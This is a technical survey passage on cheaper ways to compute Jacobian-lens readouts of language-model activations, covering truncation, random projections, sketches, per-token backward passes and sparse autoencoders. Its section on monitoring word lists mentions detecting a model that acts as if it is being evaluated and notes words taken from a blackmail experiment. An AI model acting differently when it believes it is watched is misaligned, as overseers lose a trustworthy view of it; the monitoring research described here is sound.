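A token in the last row gets a J-lens vector of zero. Its score before the softmax is zero for every activation, so the lens can't detect the token however strongly the model represents it. More prompts would not help, because they bring the estimate closer to the truncated matrix instead of the full one. Approximating $J - I$ is safer because, when the learned part has no effect on a token, the lens uses the token's unembedding vector, as the logit lens does.

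Truncation can do more harm on real activations than the Frobenius error suggests. The contribution of direction $v_i$ to a readout is proportional to $\sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot h)$, so a direction with a small singular value can matter if the activation $h$ is large along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the singular values of the averaged Jacobian don't determine how much of the activations' variance its leading directions contain. Akbari and colleagues similarly point out that the top directions are the best ones to protect from rounding errors if those errors are equally large in all directions, but not necessarily otherwise. They rotate the activations beforehand to make the errors more even.

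Choosing the subspace from the activations alone would be a mistake, though. Mackey and colleagues found that restricting the lens to the activation manifold makes it much worse, because much of the lens's explanatory power comes from the part of the Jacobian that acts perpendicular to the manifold.

Noroozi and colleagues note that a direction with a low singular value in the average Jacobian may still matter in particular contexts or at intermediate layers. This limits the exact J-lens too, but truncation also removes the direction's weak average effect, which the exact lens keeps.

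One can measure the truncation error without an exact fit by estimating the Frobenius norm of $J - \hat J$ with new random probes. Each probe takes one VJP per prompt and covers every layer at once, and a few probes are enough if the discarded part has a fairly flat spectrum.

If the error is too large, the VJPs already computed with $Q$ can be reused. They are exact rows of the Jacobian in a rotated coordinate system, so adding VJPs for all the remaining perpendicular directions gives the exact matrix. A compromise is to divide those directions among the prompts, like the complementary probes described earlier. This removes the truncation bias and confines the added noise to the weaker part of the Jacobian.

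## Random projections for comparing Jacobians and for cheaper backpropagation

Measuring how much two Jacobians differ requires only the distance and angle between them. A random projection approximately preserves both while discarding almost all other information, whereas a low-rank approximation is meant to reproduce the Jacobian itself.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Suppose we multiply $n$ vectors with $d$ coordinates each by the same $k \times d$ matrix $G$, whose entries are independent Gaussians with variance $1/k$. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, published in 1984, guarantees that if $k$ is a sufficiently large multiple of $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$, there is a good chance that every distance between the vectors changes by a factor between $1 - \varepsilon$ and $1 + \varepsilon$. The required $k$ does not depend on $d$.

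Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, explains the proof. For one fixed vector $x$, the squared length of $Gx$ has the right mean and a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/k}$, whatever $d$ is. Large errors are exponentially rare:

$$\Pr\left(\left|\frac{\|Gx\|^2}{\|x\|^2} - 1\right| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-ck\varepsilon^2},$$

where $c$ is a constant. One applies this bound to the difference between each pair of vectors. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so if each has a failure probability of at most $1/n^2$, the chance that any of them fails is below one half.

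*Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Rojo and Nguyen, 2010) gives the usual explicit condition for projecting $n$ vectors to $k$ dimensions with tolerance $\varepsilon$ as $k \ge 24 \ln n/(3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3)$, and improves it by at least 13%. For 1,000 vectors and a tolerance of 20%, the usual condition requires 1,595 dimensions, whether the vectors have ten thousand coordinates or ten billion. A million vectors would need only twice as many. Halving the tolerance to 10% raises the requirement for 1,000 vectors to 5,921, more than the 4,096 coordinates of Olmo 3's residual stream. The lemma is therefore most useful for much longer vectors, such as whole matrices or gradients.

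Freksen also shows that the projection changes the dot product of $x$ and $y$ by at most $\varepsilon\|x\|\|y\|$. A cosine similarity of 0.9 therefore stays near 0.9, but one of 0.01 can be smaller than the error.

No other kind of map does much better than a random matrix. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved that for nearly all useful tolerances, some sets of vectors need on the order of $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions even if the map is nonlinear. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, settled the remaining cases with a construction that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found. The construction improves on a random matrix only at very tight tolerances, and it requires knowing the vectors in advance, whereas a random matrix can be chosen before computing any Jacobians.

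### Following a model through training

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* applies random projection to 24 checkpoints from pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension. It uses the same 32 probes at every checkpoint, which takes 32 products per prompt instead of 4,096. With 25 documents per checkpoint, the whole series takes 19,200 products, fewer than an exact fit on five documents at one checkpoint.

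Let the rows of $Z$ be the $k$ probes, scaled to unit length, and let $A$ and $B$ be the Jacobians at two checkpoints. The sketches $ZA$ and $ZB$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle ZA, ZB\rangle = \frac{k}{d}\,\langle A, B\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The factor $k/d$ cancels in a cosine similarity, so the cosine between the sketches estimates the cosine between the matrices.

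The lemma alone would not justify using only 32 probes, since its explicit condition requires 734 dimensions for 24 arbitrary vectors at a tolerance of 20%. But each probe multiplies all 4,096 columns of the matrix, and the errors in different columns partly cancel. As with the Frobenius norm, the relative error of the estimated squared distance is about $\sqrt{2/(kr)}$, where $r$ is now the effective rank of $A - B$. With 32 probes, the error is 2.5% at an effective rank of 100 and 25% in the worst case, when $A - B$ has rank one.

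This error is proportional to the change, not to the size of the matrices, so the probes measure small changes as reliably as large ones. In practice, the noise floor from the choice of documents limits the comparison before this error does.

This only works if both checkpoints use the same probes. If training changes the 5 to a 6 in the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the probe (1, 1) gives (7, 5) before the change and (7, 6) after. The squared distance between these products is 1, which is also the true squared distance between the matrices. If the matrix stays the same but the probe is (1, 1) at the first checkpoint and (1, −1) at the second, the products are (7, 5) and (−1, −5). The change of probe alone makes the Jacobian appear to drift, with a squared distance of 164 and a cosine of −0.73 between the products.

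As in randomized SVD, all prompts at a given checkpoint must also use the same probes, because products with unrelated probes would average toward zero.

Estimating the whole matrix, by contrast, needs fresh probes, because the same 32 would leave the other 4,064 directions unmeasured. A comparison can reuse the same 32 because it needs only a random sample of directions. The resulting sketch can be used to estimate how much the Jacobian changed, but not which tokens' readouts changed.

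Subtracting each probe from its product with the Jacobian removes the identity part, and this made the measured path through training monotone. The probes come from a published random seed, so anyone can regenerate them and add another checkpoint to the series.

### A left sketch as a training penalty

Multiplying a Jacobian from the left by a short, wide matrix gives a left sketch, which takes one VJP per row. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly. On the way to such a copy, one singular value of the model's input–output Jacobian temporarily rises far above the others. In *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026) therefore use a left sketch to penalize large leading singular values during training.

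The images have 1,024 pixels, so the full Jacobian would take 1,024 VJPs per example. Jaziri and colleagues instead choose a fixed matrix $W$ with eight orthonormal rows and compute $WJ$ with eight VJPs. The penalty is the square of the largest singular value of $WJ$, which they compute from the 8 × 8 matrix $WJJ^\top W^\top$. They apply the penalty to only 32 of the 512 examples in each batch, choosing those where the ordinary loss is most sensitive to the input.

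On a set of 4,096 small face images, the share of generated images that copied a training image fell from 8.80% to 1.56%. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image quality, worsened from 54.9 to 59.8, though removing exact copies can itself worsen that score. Each training step took 3.84 times as long. Computing the sketch took 237 milliseconds, differentiating through it to update the weights took another 520, and the singular value calculation took 1.

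Jaziri and colleagues warn that the singular values of $WJ$ are not exact estimates of those of $J$. The Frobenius norm can be corrected, because a randomly oriented $W$ with $k$ rows preserves, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of the squared norm. No such correction exists for the largest singular value. If $J$ is the identity, the largest singular value of $WJ$ is 1, which is correct. If $J$ has a single nonzero singular value of 10, the sketch typically shrinks it to about $10\sqrt{8/1024}$, or 0.88, for $k = 8$ and $d = 1024$. Someone comparing only the sketches would therefore judge the second matrix slightly weaker than the first, although its largest singular value is ten times as large.

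Another risk of training against a fixed sketch is that the optimizer could in principle reduce the eight measured combinations without reducing the rest. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss guarantee doesn't rule this out because it applies to vectors that don't depend on the projection, and here the optimizer adjusts the Jacobian to make this particular projection small. That doesn't seem to have happened, since Jaziri and colleagues found that the penalty affected the full spectrum and slowed the growth of the dominant singular value.

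When one input direction dominates, a sketch preserves that direction better than its singular value. Each row of $WJ$ is a weighted sum of the input directions $v_i$, with weights proportional to $\sigma_i$, so a very large $\sigma_1$ makes all the rows point roughly along $v_1$. Jaziri and colleagues also used this direction to steer generation away from copies, by reversing the part of the model's step that lies along it. With one common sampling method, steering with the full Jacobian reduced the rate of copying late in training from 51.6% to 7.6%. With a 64-row sketch, the aggregate rate was 10.0%, and smaller sketches generally worked worse.

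### Structured sketches

When the vectors already exist, the projection can be the bottleneck. Multiplying a vector of length $N$ by a dense $k \times N$ random matrix takes $kN$ multiplications and requires storing $kN$ numbers. Structured sketches replace the dense matrix with a random operation that needs much less computation and memory.

CountSketch multiplies each row of a matrix by a random sign and adds it to one of $s$ buckets, chosen at random. If the rows (4, 5) and (1, 2) land in the same bucket, they sum to ±(5, 7) when their signs agree and ±(3, 3) when their signs differ. The squared lengths of these sums are 74 and 18, which average to 46, the sum of the original rows' squared lengths. Rows that share a bucket therefore introduce errors, but the errors cancel on average.

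Hadamard-type transforms flip the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, mix all the coordinates with a fast transform and then keep a few of the results. The mixing makes the sampling less likely to miss vectors concentrated in a few coordinates. For example, keeping two random coordinates of (1, 0, 0, 0) would lose the vector half the time. The Hadamard transform turns it into (½, ½, ½, ½), and any two of these coordinates, multiplied by √2, give a vector with the correct length of 1. The transform takes on the order of $N \log N$ operations, and a Fourier or cosine transform can replace it.

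*Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) tested such transforms on gradients with respect to all the weights of GPT-2. The dot product of two examples' gradients indicates how much training on one would affect the other. Dense projection scaled badly. On a V100 GPU, projecting even a single layer's gradient to 4,096 dimensions took about 0.77 seconds and had to be done in batches of 128 output dimensions. AFJL, one of Schioppa's structured sketches, projected the whole gradient in 0.116 seconds. On a TPU, Google's AI chip, AFJL took 0.089 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for an older fast transform. The older transform was slow there mainly because it looked up scattered memory locations, rather than because it needed more arithmetic.

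With 4,096 dimensions, dot products from AFJL had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true dot products. A slower variant, AFFD, reached the same correlation with 1,024 dimensions. Both methods needed eight times as many dimensions to reach 0.99. The common shortcut of using only one layer's gradient never gave a correlation above 0.90.

Webb, Jerad and Cartis (2026), in *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, train small networks to solve differential equations and sketch the Jacobian on both sides. The Jacobian has a row for each point where they check the equation and a column for each weight. They compress the rows with CountSketch and the columns with a cosine transform. The columns need a transform that nearly preserves geometry because the computed training step must be mapped back to the weights. CountSketch is cruder,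 but it is enough for the rows because nothing has to be mapped back to them.

CountSketch saves a great deal of memory because one can compute the rows in batches and add each batch to the buckets. On one H100 GPU, row compression alone handled a 1,048,576 by 252,503 Jacobian in 7.8 seconds, while every method without it ran out of memory. The full matrix would take about a terabyte at 32-bit precision. For a smaller network with 1,447 weights, CountSketch added 0.01 seconds to the 0.153 seconds that the derivatives took.

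Those timings also show why structured sketches don't speed up a fit of the Jacobian lens. Webb and colleagues still differentiate every row before compressing it, and computing derivatives takes most of the time in a lens fit. Generating 32 random probes takes negligible time compared with backpropagating them through billions of weights. The sketches would be more useful during an exact fit, which briefly produces a full matrix for every prompt. Reducing each matrix to a few thousand numbers before discarding it would be enough to group prompts with similar Jacobians.

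### Randomness inside the backward pass

All the methods so far compute fewer products or store less of them. Another approach is to skip part of the arithmetic at every layer, so that each product takes less computation. *Unbiased Approximate Vector-Jacobian Products for Efficient Backpropagation* (Bakong, Massoulié and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for training.

An exact backward step multiplies the cotangent $g$ by a layer's transposed weight matrix. Before this multiplication, the randomized step keeps coordinate $i$ of $g$ with probability $p_i$ and divides it by $p_i$; otherwise it sets the coordinate to zero. The software can skip the column of the transposed matrix that corresponds to each zero. In the two-layer example from the earlier explanation of VJPs, the last backward step turns the cotangent (4, 2) into (8, 2). If each coordinate is kept independently with probability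 one half, the four equally likely results are (16, 4), (8, 8), (8, −4) and (0, 0). Their average is (8, 2), so the step is unbiased. If the random choices at different layers are independent, the whole backward pass is also unbiased.

However, the noise accumulates. Bakong and colleagues show that the squared error after each layer is the error that layer adds plus the error from later layers after it passes through the layer's Jacobian. The error from later layers fades if that Jacobian shrinks vectors and can grow if it stretches them.

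A simple calculation shows how much the architecture matters. With a uniform probability $p$, the expected squared length of the masked vector is $1/p$ times the original. In a plain chain of $L$ layers that preserve length, the relative squared error is therefore $p^{-L} - 1$. In a transformer, the residual stream carries most of the signal past each layer exactly, and only the layer's own contribution becomes noisy. If that contribution is perpendicular to the signal and has a fraction $a$ of its squared length, the relative squared error is

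$$\left(\frac{1 + a/p}{1 + a}\right)^{L} - 1.$$

The table uses ten layers, which is the distance from layer 20 to the target layer in the Olmo release. It also uses $a = 0.07$, which roughly doubles the squared length over those layers and corresponds to a learned part about as large as the identity.

| Share of coordinates kept | Error in a plain chain | Error with a residual stream |
|---|---|---|
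| 90% | 137% | 27% |
| 50% | 32 times the signal | 94% |
| 10% | 100,000 times the signal | 10 times the signal |

Training can tolerate considerable noise because each batch of data already gives a noisy gradient. If the batch noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the approximation adds $V$, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to $\sigma^2 + V$. Bakong and colleagues conclude that the approximation pays off when

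$$\rho(V)\,(\sigma^2 + V) \le \rho(0)\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the computation per step. If $V$ equals $\sigma^2$, for example, each step must take at most half as much computation as before.

In experiments on handwritten digits, choosing the probabilities according to the data worked better than uniform masking. Randomizing only the last layer hurt accuracy more than randomizing only the first, as one would expect, because noise from the last layer reaches the gradients of all the others. In two larger image classifiers, one of them a transformer with nine blocks, keeping between 5% and 50% of the coordinates during training reduced accuracy only modestly, even when the share was fairly small. The sketch with the least noise at each layer was not consistently the best overall, perhaps because it does not account for how later steps of the backward pass change that noise.

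The method probably would not save computation in a Jacobian fit. The same condition applies, with the variation between prompts in place of batch noise. On Olmo 3, that variation makes up only about a quarter of a single prompt's squared Jacobian norm, so it would mask little added noise. In the calculation above, keeping half the coordinates would require 4.6 times as many prompts for the same accuracy. Even if each product took half as long, the fit would take 2.3 times as much computation. Keeping 90% would still increase the computation by about 18%. The method would match an exact fit's computation only within about three layers of the target, where an exact fit already takes little.

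Data-dependent sampling probabilities could improve these figures. An exact fit starts each backward pass from a one-hot cotangent, and much of the signal stays in that coordinate as it travels back along the residual stream. Always keeping the largest coordinates and sampling the rest would therefore add much less noise than uniform masking. But a practical fit sends dozens of cotangents back together, each concentrated in a different coordinate. Separate masks would need different parts of the weight matrix, so the fit would lose much of the speed gained by processing the cotangents together. A shared mask would keep that speed but bring back much of the noise.

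## Computing only the rows, tokens or features that are needed

Random probes, sketches and masks all reduce computation but introduce some error. Someone who already knows which tokens matter can avoid that error by using a backward pass to compute each token's J-lens vector, $v = J_\ell^\top u$, directly.

### One backward pass per token

The exact fit starts each backward pass from one coordinate of the target layer. Computing a single token's vector takes only one backward pass per prompt, started from the token's unembedding vector $u$ at every target position. The results are then averaged over source positions and prompts. In the first two-by-two example, the Jacobians have rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) on one prompt and (3, 0) and (4, −3) on the other. With $u = (1, 1)$, the two VJPs are (7, 5) and (7, −3), which average to (7, 1). The averaged matrix, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 1), gives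 the same VJP. The method therefore has the same sampling error as an exact fit on the same prompts and adds no estimator error. One pass still covers every earlier layer.

The vector $u$ has to include the linear part of the model's final normalization. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* gives the method, which is to multiply each coordinate of the token's unembedding row by its learned gain and, if the model uses LayerNorm, subtract the mean of the result. A row of (1, 3) with gains of (2, 1) becomes (2, 3) without the subtraction and (−0.5, 0.5) with it, so skipping the subtraction can change the direction a great deal.

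Computing the vectors for a list of $C$ tokens takes $C$ VJPs per prompt, while the full matrix takes $d$, the hidden size. A list of 1,000 words therefore saves 84% of the VJPs at a hidden size of 6,144, but only 2% on gpt2-medium, whose hidden size is 1,024. Once $C$ reaches $d$, it is better to compute the full matrix, which gives every token's vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* used 6,000 words to match language models with one another. This was more than the hidden size of any of the models, so computing a separate VJP for each word would have saved nothing.

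Tokens that are always counted together need only one vector-Jacobian product. For example, computing it with the average of the unembedding vectors for "spider", "Spider" and "spiders" gives the average of their J-lens vectors. A contrast such as "elephant" minus "dog" also takes one product.

Some interventions need very few vectors. *JLence* swapped "France" for "China", which takes two VJPs per prompt, compared with 3,584 for the full matrix of Gemma-2-9b. On Qwen2.5-7B, the swap changed the model's answer about France's continent from Europe (probability 0.88) to Asia (0.90) and barely affected a control question about Germany's capital. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9b, the same swap also changed the answer about Germany's capital to Beijing. An edit made with exact vectors can still change other answers, because the directions for related words overlap.

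The savings multiply if only a late layer is needed too. *U-Space* (2026) studies uncertainty using the directions of anchor words at a single layer, two thirds of the way up each model. With 50 anchors and a hidden size of 5,120, computing a separate VJP for each anchor back to that layer would take about 1/300 of the arithmetic of a full fit over all layers.

### What a list leaves out

The words on the list rank in the same order as they do under the full lens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that the final normalization divides all token scores by the same positive number and the softmax preserves their order, so $v \cdot h$ alone determines the ranking.

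A word's rank in the whole vocabulary remains unknown, because thousands of unlisted words might score higher. Adding random tokens to the list gives a rough estimate of the rank. If a word outscores 300 random tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the vocabulary, or 1,500 tokens, score higher, but this bound is much too loose to show that the word is in the top ten.

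Probabilities are also unavailable, because the softmax needs every token's score. This matters for tests such as the one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which uses the total probability of groups of tokens to detect whether a model behaves as if it were being evaluated. Applying the softmax to the list alone is misleading, because the probabilities then add up to 1 even if no listed word is relevant. A monitor for violent words would assign all the probability to them even during a question about the weather in London. Comparing each raw score with its usual range on harmless text is safer.

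Raw scores still lack the normalization factor, which depends on the length of $J_\ell h$. About 50 additional VJPs per prompt can estimate this length, using the same random probes on every prompt. Each probe's VJPs are averaged over the prompts, and the dot product of that average with $h$ is squared. The mean of these squares over the probes estimates $\|J_\ell h\|^2$ to within about 20%, which gives the length to within about 10%.

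The more serious loss is that the readout can't show a concept nobody listed. When *JLence* asked Qwen2.5-7B what it was afraid of, the model answered "Darkness", but the Chinese word for "unknown" dominated the J-lens readout. A list of English words would have missed it. Gong and colleagues gave a model a puzzle with contradictory premises, and it answered as if nothing were wrong. Their method found "contradiction between the statements" in the activations, a phrase that few people would think to monitor.

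That phrase is also more than one token, and adding or averaging its tokens' vectors loses the word order, so "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. To test averaging, Gong and colleagues split 500 single-token words into two tokens each, such as "air" and "port". The average of the two tokens' vectors was closest to the original word's vector in only 23% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Their Concept Lens instead runs the model on the whole phrase and derives a vector from the model's later activations, which identified the right word at least 98% of the time.

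In the same study, the Concept Lens was much better at scoring the right phrase than at proposing it. The method proposes phrases from the first tokens that a J-lens or R-lens ranks highly, then scores them. Across five models, it placed the right phrase in the top ten for 23% to 62% of prompts. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, that rate rose to between 80% and 99%.

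One can often choose a good list of words without computing the full matrix. Gurnee and colleagues took the 28 words in the blackmail experiment from full readouts, but reading a known activation needs only one JVP per prompt. Reading 50 activations from one layer and then computing vectors for 28 words would take 78 products per prompt instead of 6,144. Even if each JVP took several passes, this would take far less computation than a full fit. The list could still miss words that matter only in activations outside the sample.

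### Monitoring a list while the model runs

Once the vectors are available, each score is a dot product. Scoring $C$ words takes $2Cd$ operations per layer and token, while a full-vocabulary readout takes $2d^2 + 2dV$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. The first term is for multiplying by the Jacobian and the second for the unembedding. A standard model with $L$ layers needs about $24Ld^2$ operations per token, not counting its own unembedding. Reading $K$ layers therefore adds these fractions of a forward pass:

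$$\text{list: } \frac{KC}{12Ld}, \qquad \text{full vocabulary: } \frac{K(d+V)}{12Ld}.$$

The table compares gpt2-medium, which has 24 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, with a larger model that has 80 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

| Readout | gpt2-medium | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words, five layers | 1.7% | 0.06% |
| Full vocabulary, one layer | 17% | 1.7% |
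| Full vocabulary, five layers | 87% | 8.7% |
| Full vocabulary, 24 layers | 417% | 42% |

In tests on gpt2-medium, monitoring even a short list of tokens slowed generation by about 1.2%, because starting a GPU operation takes some time even when the operation is small. Full-vocabulary readouts slowed generation less than their share of the arithmetic would suggest, probably because generating one text at a time leaves much of the GPU idle. A busy server would have less spare capacity.

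Multiplying by the Jacobian takes 2% of the arithmetic in a full readout on gpt2-medium, so compressing the Jacobian would hardly speed up monitoring. Shortening the vocabulary speeds it up much more, and works just as well with vectors taken from a full fit.

A list also makes it easier to recover the time spent on fitting. Gu and colleagues calculate that a J-lens fitted on $P$ prompts takes less total time than the first-order version of their own method once it has been applied to about $Pd/(L+1)$ sequences at every layer. For 100 prompts, 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, that is about 12,400 sequences. With a list of 100 words, the number of words $C$ replaces $d$ and the total falls to about 300 sequences, though the lens then covers only those words.

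### Features instead of tokens

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to write each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Features often correspond to recognizable concepts. The encoder computes the weights, and the decoder adds up the weighted directions. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train one SAE on the inputs and another on the outputs of an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. They then study the Jacobian from the input features to the output features.

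With 32,000 features on each side, this Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But each SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features for any token and sets the rest to zero. Farnik and colleagues include this step in the function they differentiate, so the derivatives for inactive features are exactly zero, which leaves a 32 × 32 block of 1,024 entries per token.

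For an MLP of the kind in GPT-2, the block also has a closed form. Let the columns of $D$ be the decoder directions of the active input features, and the rows of $E$ the encoder directions of the active output features. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's weight matrices and $\phi'$ is the slope of its activation function at each hidden unit, the chain rule gives

$$J_{\text{active}} = (E\,W_2)\;\text{diag}(\phi')\;(W_1 D).$$

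This takes three matrix multiplications, whereas automatic differentiation would need 32 backward passes through the MLP. In the earlier two-layer example, suppose the only active input feature has $D = (1, 1)$ and the only active output feature has $E = (1, 1)$. Then $W_1D$ is (2, 1), and multiplying by the slopes (4, 2) gives (8, 2). The dot product with $EW_2 = (2, 4)$ is 24, which is the block's only entry.

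During training, Farnik and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, which pushes most of them toward zero. They want each output feature to depend on only a few input features, so that people can follow the computation. On Pythia-70m, training the pair of SAEs took 72 minutes. One ordinary SAE took 33 minutes, so two would take 66, and the Jacobian added only about 9%.

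On the larger Pythia-410m, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries. At a suitable strength, it only slightly reduced the SAEs' ability to preserve the model's performance, and the features stayed about as interpretable. Jacobians from trained models had fewer large entries than those from the same architectures with random weights, which Farnik and colleagues take as evidence that models learn to compute sparsely.

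Differences in scale and basis could distort that last comparison, because Farnik and colleagues count entries above fixed thresholds. If training only shrank an MLP's output tenfold, entries of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.02 would become 0.05, 0.005 and 0.002. Only one would still exceed a threshold of 0.01, although the pattern of connections would be the same. Dividing by the matrix's overall size would correct for this, but not for a stretch of the activations along a single output feature's direction. After such a stretch and retraining of the SAEs, that feature's entries would grow without any real change in the computation. These problems affect the comparison between penalized and ordinary SAEs less, because the MLP and its activations are the same in both.

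*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* shows that an invertible change of coordinates at a layer changes the J-lens vectors and the angles between them, but not the J-lens scores, which are the dot products of those vectors with activations.

Farnik and colleagues also tested whether these derivatives predict larger changes. They subtracted 1 from an active input feature, whose median value was 2.5. The Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly for 97.7% of feature pairs. The linearity gap therefore seems small for a single MLP, at least when one feature changes at a time.

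The method doesn't carry over directly to the Jacobian lens. It handles a single MLP without the gates that most recent models use, though Farnik and colleagues expect gates to be easy to add. The lens crosses many layers whose attention mixes positions, so its Jacobian has no comparably simple closed form. The active features also differ from token to token, so the small blocks describe different parts of the full matrix. One can still start VJPs from the encoder directions of a few chosen features in a later layer, which takes one product per feature. For all 32,000 features, computing the full Jacobian first would take fewer products.

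### Explaining one prediction

If the question is which words in a prompt most affected the model's next prediction, a single backward pass can be enough. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, define the influence of input token $t$ as

$$\text{influence}_t = \|v^\top J_t\|, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t},$$

where $x_t$ is the token's embedding, $y$ is the final normalized state at the last position, and $v$ is a direction chosen to suit the question. The influence is the largest first-order change in $v \cdot y$ that a nudge of unit length to $x_t$ can cause. Differentiating the one number $v \cdot y$, with $v$ held fixed, gives the influence of every input token at once. Unlike the J-lens, the method keeps the prompt's own Jacobian, without averaging over other texts.

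Liu and colleagues use three choices of $v$:

- Semantic Scope uses a target token's unembedding vector, to explain that token's score.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the whole predicted distribution most. This is the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix, $W_U^\top(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W_U$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities.
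- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself. Lengthening $y$ multiplies all the token scores by the same factor, which makes the prediction more confident.

In one example, Semantic Scope traced LLaMA-3.2's prediction that a person was "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia", and "conservative" to "the South".

To test the scopes, Liu and colleagues replaced the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of input tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used 1,000 passages for each of two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English, on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Fisher Scope beat input times gradient, an established method that also takes one backward pass, in all 12 comparisons. The margin was only 0.02 to 0.11, while the best scores were between 0.8 and 1.9. Zeroing random tokens scored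 0.18 to 0.42. The other two scopes had more mixed results and scored lower than input times gradient on translation with both Gemma models.

Fisher Scope has a small but consistent lead even though, unlike input times gradient, it doesn't use the correct answer. This makes it useful when several answers are acceptable, as in translation. On an RTX A4000 GPU, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and one backward pass took 0.027. At that speed, computing the full Jacobians of a model with a hidden size of 2,048 would take almost a minute, because it requires 2,048 backward passes.

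### Keeping only the strongest position pairs

One could also select token positions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* defines the energy of a position pair as the squared norm of its Jacobian, $\|J_{t \to t'}\|^2$, and finds that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total energy. Many strong pairs connect a position with itself or a near neighbor. Others share a source position that affects many later positions, or a target position that many earlier positions affect.

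*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* tests whether the weaker pairs only add noise by fitting lenses to Qwen3-8B using different subsets of pairs from the same 200 texts. The score is the number of layer and position combinations where a known intermediate concept appears in the top ten, averaged over six tasks.

| Pairs kept | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.6 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 |
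| Strongest 10% | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 |
| Each position with itself only | 17.1 |
| All except each position with itself | 15.0 |

Keeping the strongest 10% to 20% raised the average score by about 18%, although the score for multi-step reasoning fell slightly. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from one model and the work is still in progress.

Filtering this way doesn't save any backward passes, and a straightforward implementation needs many more. An ordinary backward pass adds up the effects on all targets, so keeping different targets for different sources means running each target separately. For a 128-token prompt and a hidden size of 4,096, that takes up to 524,288 VJPs instead of 4,096. Finding the strong pairs takes far fewer, because one random probe per target (128 VJPs in total) gives a rough estimate of every pair's energy. The whole procedure is practical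 for a short word list. With a list of 28 tokens, the filtered vectors would take 3,584 VJPs, plus those used to estimate the energies.

If the weight on each source-target pair is a source weight times a target weight, we can apply it without extra passes by scaling the cotangent at each target by the target's weight and the gradient at each source by the source's weight. We can drop whole source or target positions this way by setting their weights to zero, which still takes $d$ products. Keeping only each position's effect on itself doesn't fit this rule, but it also takes $d$ products. Information can't return to a position after leaving it, so we can block the gradient between positions without losing any of that effect.

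In Ostrow and colleagues' theory, averaging over later positions, including the weaker pairs, is useful in itself because it cancels responses that fluctuate from token to token and leaves the steady ones. They also propose lenses that select responses fluctuating at a chosen frequency $\omega$, by weighting each pair by $e^{-i\omega(t'-t)}$. On small transformers trained on an artificial task, changing $\omega$ brought out features that varied at the matching rate. The weight splits into $e^{-i\omega t'}$ for the target and $e^{i\omega t}$ for the source, so without a limit on the distance between positions, such a lens takes at most $2d$ products, one set for the cosine part and one for the sine.

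Random signs could reduce computation enough to make the energy filter practical for a full fit as well. One multiplies the cotangent at each target by a random sign, then multiplies each source's gradient by the sum of the signs of the targets to keep. In the earlier example with two positions, the first source's gradient would be $2s_1 + 3s_2$. Multiplying by $s_2$ gives $3 + 2s_1s_2$, which averages to 3, the effect on the second target alone. This takes $d$ products per prompt, plus the products needed for the energies, but adds noise from the unwanted pairs. There seems to be no published test of whether that noise would outweigh the benefit of filtering.

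## Replacing derivatives with regression on activations

Computing derivatives for even a short list of tokens takes one backward pass per token on every prompt, and regression avoids these passes. The method is to run the model on ordinary text, record the activations at layer $\ell$ and the final states that follow them, and fit the linear map that best predicts the final states from the activations. An identity that Charles Stein published in 1981 shows when the slope of this map equals the average Jacobian.

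### Stein's identity

Suppose $x$ has a standard normal distribution, whose density $\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi'(x) = -x\varphi(x)$. Integrating by parts turns an average of derivatives into an average of function values:

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x)] = \int f'\varphi\,dx = -\int f\varphi'\,dx = \int x f(x)\varphi(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}[x f(x)].$$

The boundary term vanishes as long as $f$ doesn't grow too fast. For $f(x) = x^3$, the left side is the mean of $3x^2$ and the right side is the mean of $x^4$, and both are 3. For a normal variable with any mean and variance, the same steps show that the mean of $f'(x)$ is $\text{Cov}(f(x), x)/\text{Var}(x)$, the slope of the least-squares line for predicting $f(x)$ from $x$.

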